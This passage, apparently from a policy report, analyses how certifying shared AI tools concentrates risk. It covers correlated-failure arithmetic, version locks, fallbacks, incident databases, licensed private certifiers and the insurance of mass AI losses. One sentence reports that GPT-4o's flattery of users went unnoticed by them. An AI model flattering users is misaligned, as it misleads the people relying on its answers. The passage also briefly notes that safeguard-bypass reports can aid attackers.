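$$E[N^2] = 1600\left[\frac{p}{m} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)r\right].$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, two independent tools fail together with probability 0.0025%.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Expected harm index |
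|---|---|---|
| Forty separate tools | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| One certified tool | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Two certified tools, independent | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Two certified tools, failing together with probability 0.3% | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Ten certified tools, independent | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ten certified tools, each pair failing together with probability 0.3% | 0.2 | 5.1 |

The single certified tool now does worse than the forty private ones, although it fails a quarter as often. Ten independent certified tools do better than either. But if any two tools fail together with probability 0.3%, no number of tools can bring the index below 4.8. Adding tools is much less useful than making sure that they fail at different times.

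The square rule is only an assumption. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the single tool is much better. The two arrangements are about equal when doubling the number of failures multiplies the harm by 2.7, and separate tools are better if harm grows faster than that. The single tool would also be better under the square rule if its yearly chance of failure were below 0.09%, but that is less than a twentieth of the private tools' rate, and no realistic trial period could confirm it.

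Drug trials are probably closer to the proportional case, because a misread biopsy in one trial doesn't make one in another trial more harmful. Airlines and emergency call centres are closer to the square, because people need the others when one fails.

Good average results can hide this risk. Hatmi (2026) argues in *The Flattening*, an essay on AI and risk management, that shared AI keeps losses low in ordinary quarters and raises them everywhere in a crisis. The average then lies between these two levels, and almost no quarter has losses near it, as with the single certified tool in the example.

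### The break-even point with review costs

A thorough review costs money, which limits how many tools it is worth certifying. Suppose that a private review costs $100,000 and a certification review $1 million, and that each must take place every year because the tools keep changing. Forty private reviews then cost $4 million. If one firm failing alone causes harm worth $h$ million, one certified tool and forty separate tools cost the same overall when

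$$1 + 8h = 4 + 1.42h,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.46$, or about $460,000. If the certifier can also approve two or ten independent tools, the cheapest of the four arrangements changes as follows.

| Harm when one firm fails alone | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about $250,000 | One certified tool |
| $250,000 to $770,000 | Two certified tools |
| $770,000 to $10 million | Forty separate tools |
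| Above about $10 million | Ten certified tools |

If the two certified tools fail together with probability 0.3%, approving both is never the cheapest choice, because the second review costs as much as before but prevents much less harm. A certifier should therefore measure how often two tools fail together before counting the second as protection.

If each review lasts five years, its yearly cost falls to a fifth, and so does each of these thresholds. The example leaves out the cost of building forty tools, and including it would favour sharing.

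### Limiting what a certificate covers

A narrow context of use keeps relying parties from using a component in cases that nobody tested. For AIM-NASH, the EMA rejected a vague reference to "the pathologist" and specified a single central pathologist. A written condition is still not as good as one that the software enforces. The AIM-NASH software, for example, only warns a laboratory that uses the wrong model of scanner.

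A version lock needs a list of everything that can change the result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often these lists are incomplete. AI developers check data, accuracy, fairness and security before releasing a system. Rerunning every check after every change takes a lot of resources, so they reuse old results when the relevant inputs appear unchanged.

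Under the rules that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla propose, an old result remains valid only if:

- an authorised party signed it
- the definition of the check has not changed
- the system's intended use and setting are the same
- every listed input is identical
- the result has not expired
- the system passed.

Reuse under these rules provably leads to the same release decision as rerunning everything, if the list of inputs is complete and the check always treats the same inputs the same way.

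They then tried nine ways of getting bad evidence past a program that enforced the rules, such as editing a failed result or borrowing evidence from another deployment. The program stopped eight. A simpler program, which verified signatures but didn't check who had signed, stopped three. Neither program stopped the ninth, in which the list left out the input that had changed.

Incomplete lists were common. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects, treating each step of a project as if it were a check. Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes it kept at least one result whose underlying code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Of the 40 cases they examined by hand, 36 involved a real gap in the list, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result. Steps that evaluate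 a model were the most exposed, which is worrying because certifiers rely on their output.

One of the projects values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers changed a line of code that affects statistics on how fair the valuations are. The evaluation code was not on the project's list, so the software would have kept the old statistics and treated them as current. The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 changes before the maintainers completed the list that August, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

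Automatically generated lists of code dependencies cut stale reuse from 3.3% of changes to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random tenth of the reused results, and fixing each gap this revealed, removed at most 22% of the stale reuse. A certifier would do better to require an automatically generated list than to trust the applicant's list and spot-check it. However, these results come from public projects, and companies with regulated products may keep better records.

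A complete list is of little use to a customer who cannot tell which model is running. Publicly repeatable tests, an idea under discussion in 2026, would address this. The developer would give each version a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files. The certifier would run its tests inside protected hardware that recorded every input and output. The developer would also deposit a copy of the model for later release, perhaps once public models had surpassed it, so that anyone could repeat the tests. Until then, a cryptographic proof could show, without revealing the model, that the version with that hash had produced a particular answer.

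This would expose a swapped model or a missing transcript, but not a badly chosen test. CrowdStrike's tests were repeatable, and the faulty code would have passed them every time.

### Limiting how far a fault spreads

None of the cases included a limit on market share, so the argument for one rests on arithmetic and on signs of concentration, such as the ten products that supported 23% of certified smartcards. In the forty-firm example, capping each tool at half the market can reduce the index from 8 to 4, but the cap helps only if the second tool's yearly failure rate is below about 1.5%. If that rate is 2%, as it is for the private tools, the index rises to about 10.

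A cap would also conflict with some existing law. For example, the law lets anyone use a qualified drug-development tool for its approved purpose, so Congress would probably have to change the law before the FDA could turn a sponsor away. A government buyer could more easily limit its own agencies' dependence on one supplier, but it would need to know how many agencies use each product, and FedRAMP no longer publishes that figure.

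There is better evidence for approving a second source. Knight and Leveson found that a second version of a program can prevent most failures even when the two versions are far from independent. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning about AI suppliers from research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. Certifiers should therefore run both products on the same cases and publish how often they fail together.

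Relying parties gain more if each can use both tools. If all forty firms ran both and could continue when only one failed, the index would be 0.04 if the tools failed independently and 4.8 if they failed together with probability 0.3%. Running both costs more than splitting the market, and the benefit depends even more on low correlation between the tools' failures.

Staged release suits faults that appear quickly and obviously, like CrowdStrike's, but not rare ones like the suspected A320 fault. If all of a certified tool's failures come from updates, the provider sends each update to four firms first, and this trial reveals 80% of the faults, the index falls from 8 to about 1.7. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar progression for AI agents, from simulation to gradually greater exposure, with several kinds of test along the way. An AI trial group needs someone who checks the answers,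 because users' approval did not reveal GPT-4o's flattery.

### Reporting faults and withdrawing approval

Incident reporting warns all users about a problem that one of them has had. One flight that injured people led to a repair across the A320 fleet, and the State Department's alert protected 21 other organisations. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at NIST, modelled on one that NASA has run for US aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties.

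The CSIS proposal would make reporting voluntary for routine incidents and compulsory for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. A July 2026 law in Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to publish than software flaws, because learning that a model invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. This holds for ordinary mistakes, but a report on how someone got past a model's safeguards could be as useful to attackers as a software flaw, so the database would need a way to delay publishing some details.

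For certified components, the reports should name the exact version and determination. Otherwise, forty complaints about one fault could look like forty unrelated problems.

News of a revocation has to reach the people who use the component, including those who bought it inside another product. The Infineon case is the clearest warning, because certified products often stayed in use for more than a year after a component's certificate was archived. The FAA's rule that developers keep a list of their users is a simple remedy. It becomes more useful with each layer of resale, provided that every reseller keeps a list too.

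Revoking a certification can itself cause a common-mode failure. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, every customer lost it the same day. A certifier that finds a fault should therefore choose among several responses, such as a warning, a ban on new uses, a deadline for replacement and an immediate stop. EASA's directive on the A320 was close to an immediate stop, but it came with a named replacement that was ready to install. Where no replacement exists, an immediate stop makes sense only if continued use would do more harm than losing the component.

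### Keeping a dissimilar fallback

Unlike most of the other safeguards, a dissimilar fallback protects against faults that nobody predicted. If all forty firms have the same fallback, and it fails one time in ten, independently of the certified tool, the index falls from 8 to 0.8. If the firms have different fallbacks that also fail independently of each other, the index falls to about 0.1. Estonia's Mobile-ID gave some people another way to sign documents when the government suspended their cards.

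For many AI uses, the obvious fallback is the people who did the work before. That option weakens as they retire or lose practice. A hospital that has used a certified AI tool to read images for ten years may still be allowed to return to manual reading but no longer have enough staff who can do it. Maintaining the fallback therefore requires staff to keep doing some of the work without the tool.

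A fallback also needs a trigger. To detect silent errors, relying parties need to regularly compare the tool's results with those of an independent method on a sample of cases.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow context of use | More determinations, and delays for useful applications outside them | Certifier |
| Version lock | Repeated reviews and slower repairs | Certifier |
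| Limit on market share | A worse tool for some users | Government buyers for their own agencies, legislatures for everyone else |
| Second source with measured correlation | Another full review and a large shared test set | Certifier, large buyer or insurer |
| Staged release | Later protection for users at the back of the queue | Provider, or certifier as a condition of approval |
| Incident reporting | Staff time and the risk of lawsuits | Legislature or certifier |
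| Revocation with notice | A register of users, and disruption when approval ends | Certifier, with legal powers if the stop is compulsory |
| Dissimilar fallback | A second system or staff who stay in practice | Regulator of the industry, or the relying party itself |

The relying party has a weak incentive to pay for some of these safeguards. Many firms will buy a fallback because it protects them. Measuring error correlation, keeping a user register or running an incident database mostly protects others, so a certifier or legislature has to require it.

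### Repositories of certified modules

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes extending certification to the small building blocks of ordinary software. AI now writes and assembles much of that software, often from components of uncertain origin. In the proposed repositories, people and automated tools would review each module for security, record its origin and how its developers built it, and define precisely how other software may use it. The modules would have different levels of assurance, and AI coding agents would have to build from them.

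Enyedi's examples show how far a bad component can spread. Attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates. Another attacker gained the trust of the volunteers behind XZ Utils and added a backdoor to the compression tool, on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. Attackers kept exploiting a flaw in the Log4j logging library for years after its discovery.

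A repository would make it easier to trace who uses a faulty module, which was difficult with Infineon's library, but it would also increase dependence on approved modules. SolarWinds' malicious updates carried valid digital signatures, so reviewers would have had to examine how the company built its software as well as verify where the updates came from. Reviewers would also have to catch honest mistakes, and Enyedi proposes a design without testing whether they could keep up with the volume of AI-written code. The approach seems most promising for small modules that rarely change, because engineers can sometimes prove that such code meets its specification. Enyedi cites an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines that has such a proof.

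Lee and colleagues similarly suggest a registry of verified safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Agencies could use it to compare systems and trace changes between versions. The registry would share the reasoning as well as the verdict, so anyone relying on a safety case could see which assumptions did not fit their own situation.

### Licensed private certifiers

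Governments may not have enough experts to examine AI products themselves. Several US states are considering or trying independent verification organisations, which are private certifiers licensed by the state. In the version promoted by the non-profit Fathom, government sets the required outcomes, competing certifiers check whether products achieve them, and AI companies choose whether to take part (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*). CSIS supports the idea in a report that Fathom sponsored.

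| State | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Law signed in June 2026 | Pilot from July 2027 with up to five licensed certifiers; verification counts as evidence in civil lawsuits |
| California | Two laws signed in September 2026 | Criteria for certifiers, and a register of AI auditors by January 2029 |
| Ohio | Bill in committee in August 2026 | Verification creates a presumption against liability for the harms it covers |
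| Minnesota | Bill | A state licence for certifiers |

Starting in 2029, the California laws will bar unregistered auditors from assessing compliance with state AI rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the auditor bill described procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. Removing an auditor would leave relying parties in doubt about every product it had approved, so the state would need a rule on whether those approvals lapse, continue or go to another auditor for review.

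Competing certifiers could be less likely to miss the same flaws if they used different methods. Infineon's leak went undetected through about 80 evaluations partly because the laboratories worked from common guidance. But competition can also reward leniency, since the company seeking approval chooses and pays its certifier. Ohio's bill would bar a certifier's staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify, but the certifier would still have an interest in keeping its clients. Assigning certifiers at random, or having a second one recheck a sample of approvals, would address that interest more directly.

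The legal reward also needs care. Under the Ohio bill, a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a serious misrepresentation to the certifier, or concealment of a risk that emerged later. The last exception gives developers a good reason to report faults. But if a certifier honestly missed a fault, the presumption would protect the developer in every resulting case, which could leave thousands of people without compensation.

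Connecticut's smaller legal benefit seems safer for a first trial. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' certifiers. Recognising them would save companies from repeating reviews in each state, but it would spread one certifier's mistakes to other states.

### Why insurers worry about correlated losses

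Suppose an insurer covers the forty firms and each failure costs it $10 million. If the firms use separate tools, the insurer expects to pay $8 million a year, and $50 million in reserves would be enough in all but about one year in 7,000. If they all use the certified tool, it expects to pay only $2 million a year, but the risk is much harder to insure because it needs $400 million in reserves for a year in which every firm claims.

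Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one company but not a supplier's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the only new obstacle to insurance. Other threats, such as invented facts or declining accuracy, resembled risks that some insurers already cover. The comparison relied on what insurers say publicly, so it may not predict what they would pay.

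Many insurers are keeping the option not to cover AI losses. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to reporting cited by CSIS. A study by the research organisation RAND found that most insurers have not declared whether their policies cover AI losses, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). A firm that relies on a certified model might therefore discover only after a mass failure that it has no cover.

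Some experts think the alarm is excessive. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies cover some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, though CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a firm whose own tool fails, but it doesn't show that the same insurers could pay all their customers at once.

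A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. CSIS describes a layered scheme from the same group, modelled on US nuclear insurance. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry-financed fund would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions. CSIS would have the federal government cover losses above both layers. If the fund held $30 billion, taxpayers could face about $70 billion of a $100 billion loss.

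CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but to wait for better loss data before setting the amounts. The law would also have to define which model failures count. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

Insurers could also encourage firms to spread their dependence. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla advise underwriters to assess how many of their customers depend on the same models, according to Asia Insurance Review. An insurer with that information could charge firms more for using the most common model, or less for having a tested fallback. CSIS recommends a discount for systems that a recognised certifier has verified. If only one or two products qualify, that discount would reward firms for choosing safer tools but also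 push them towards the same ones.
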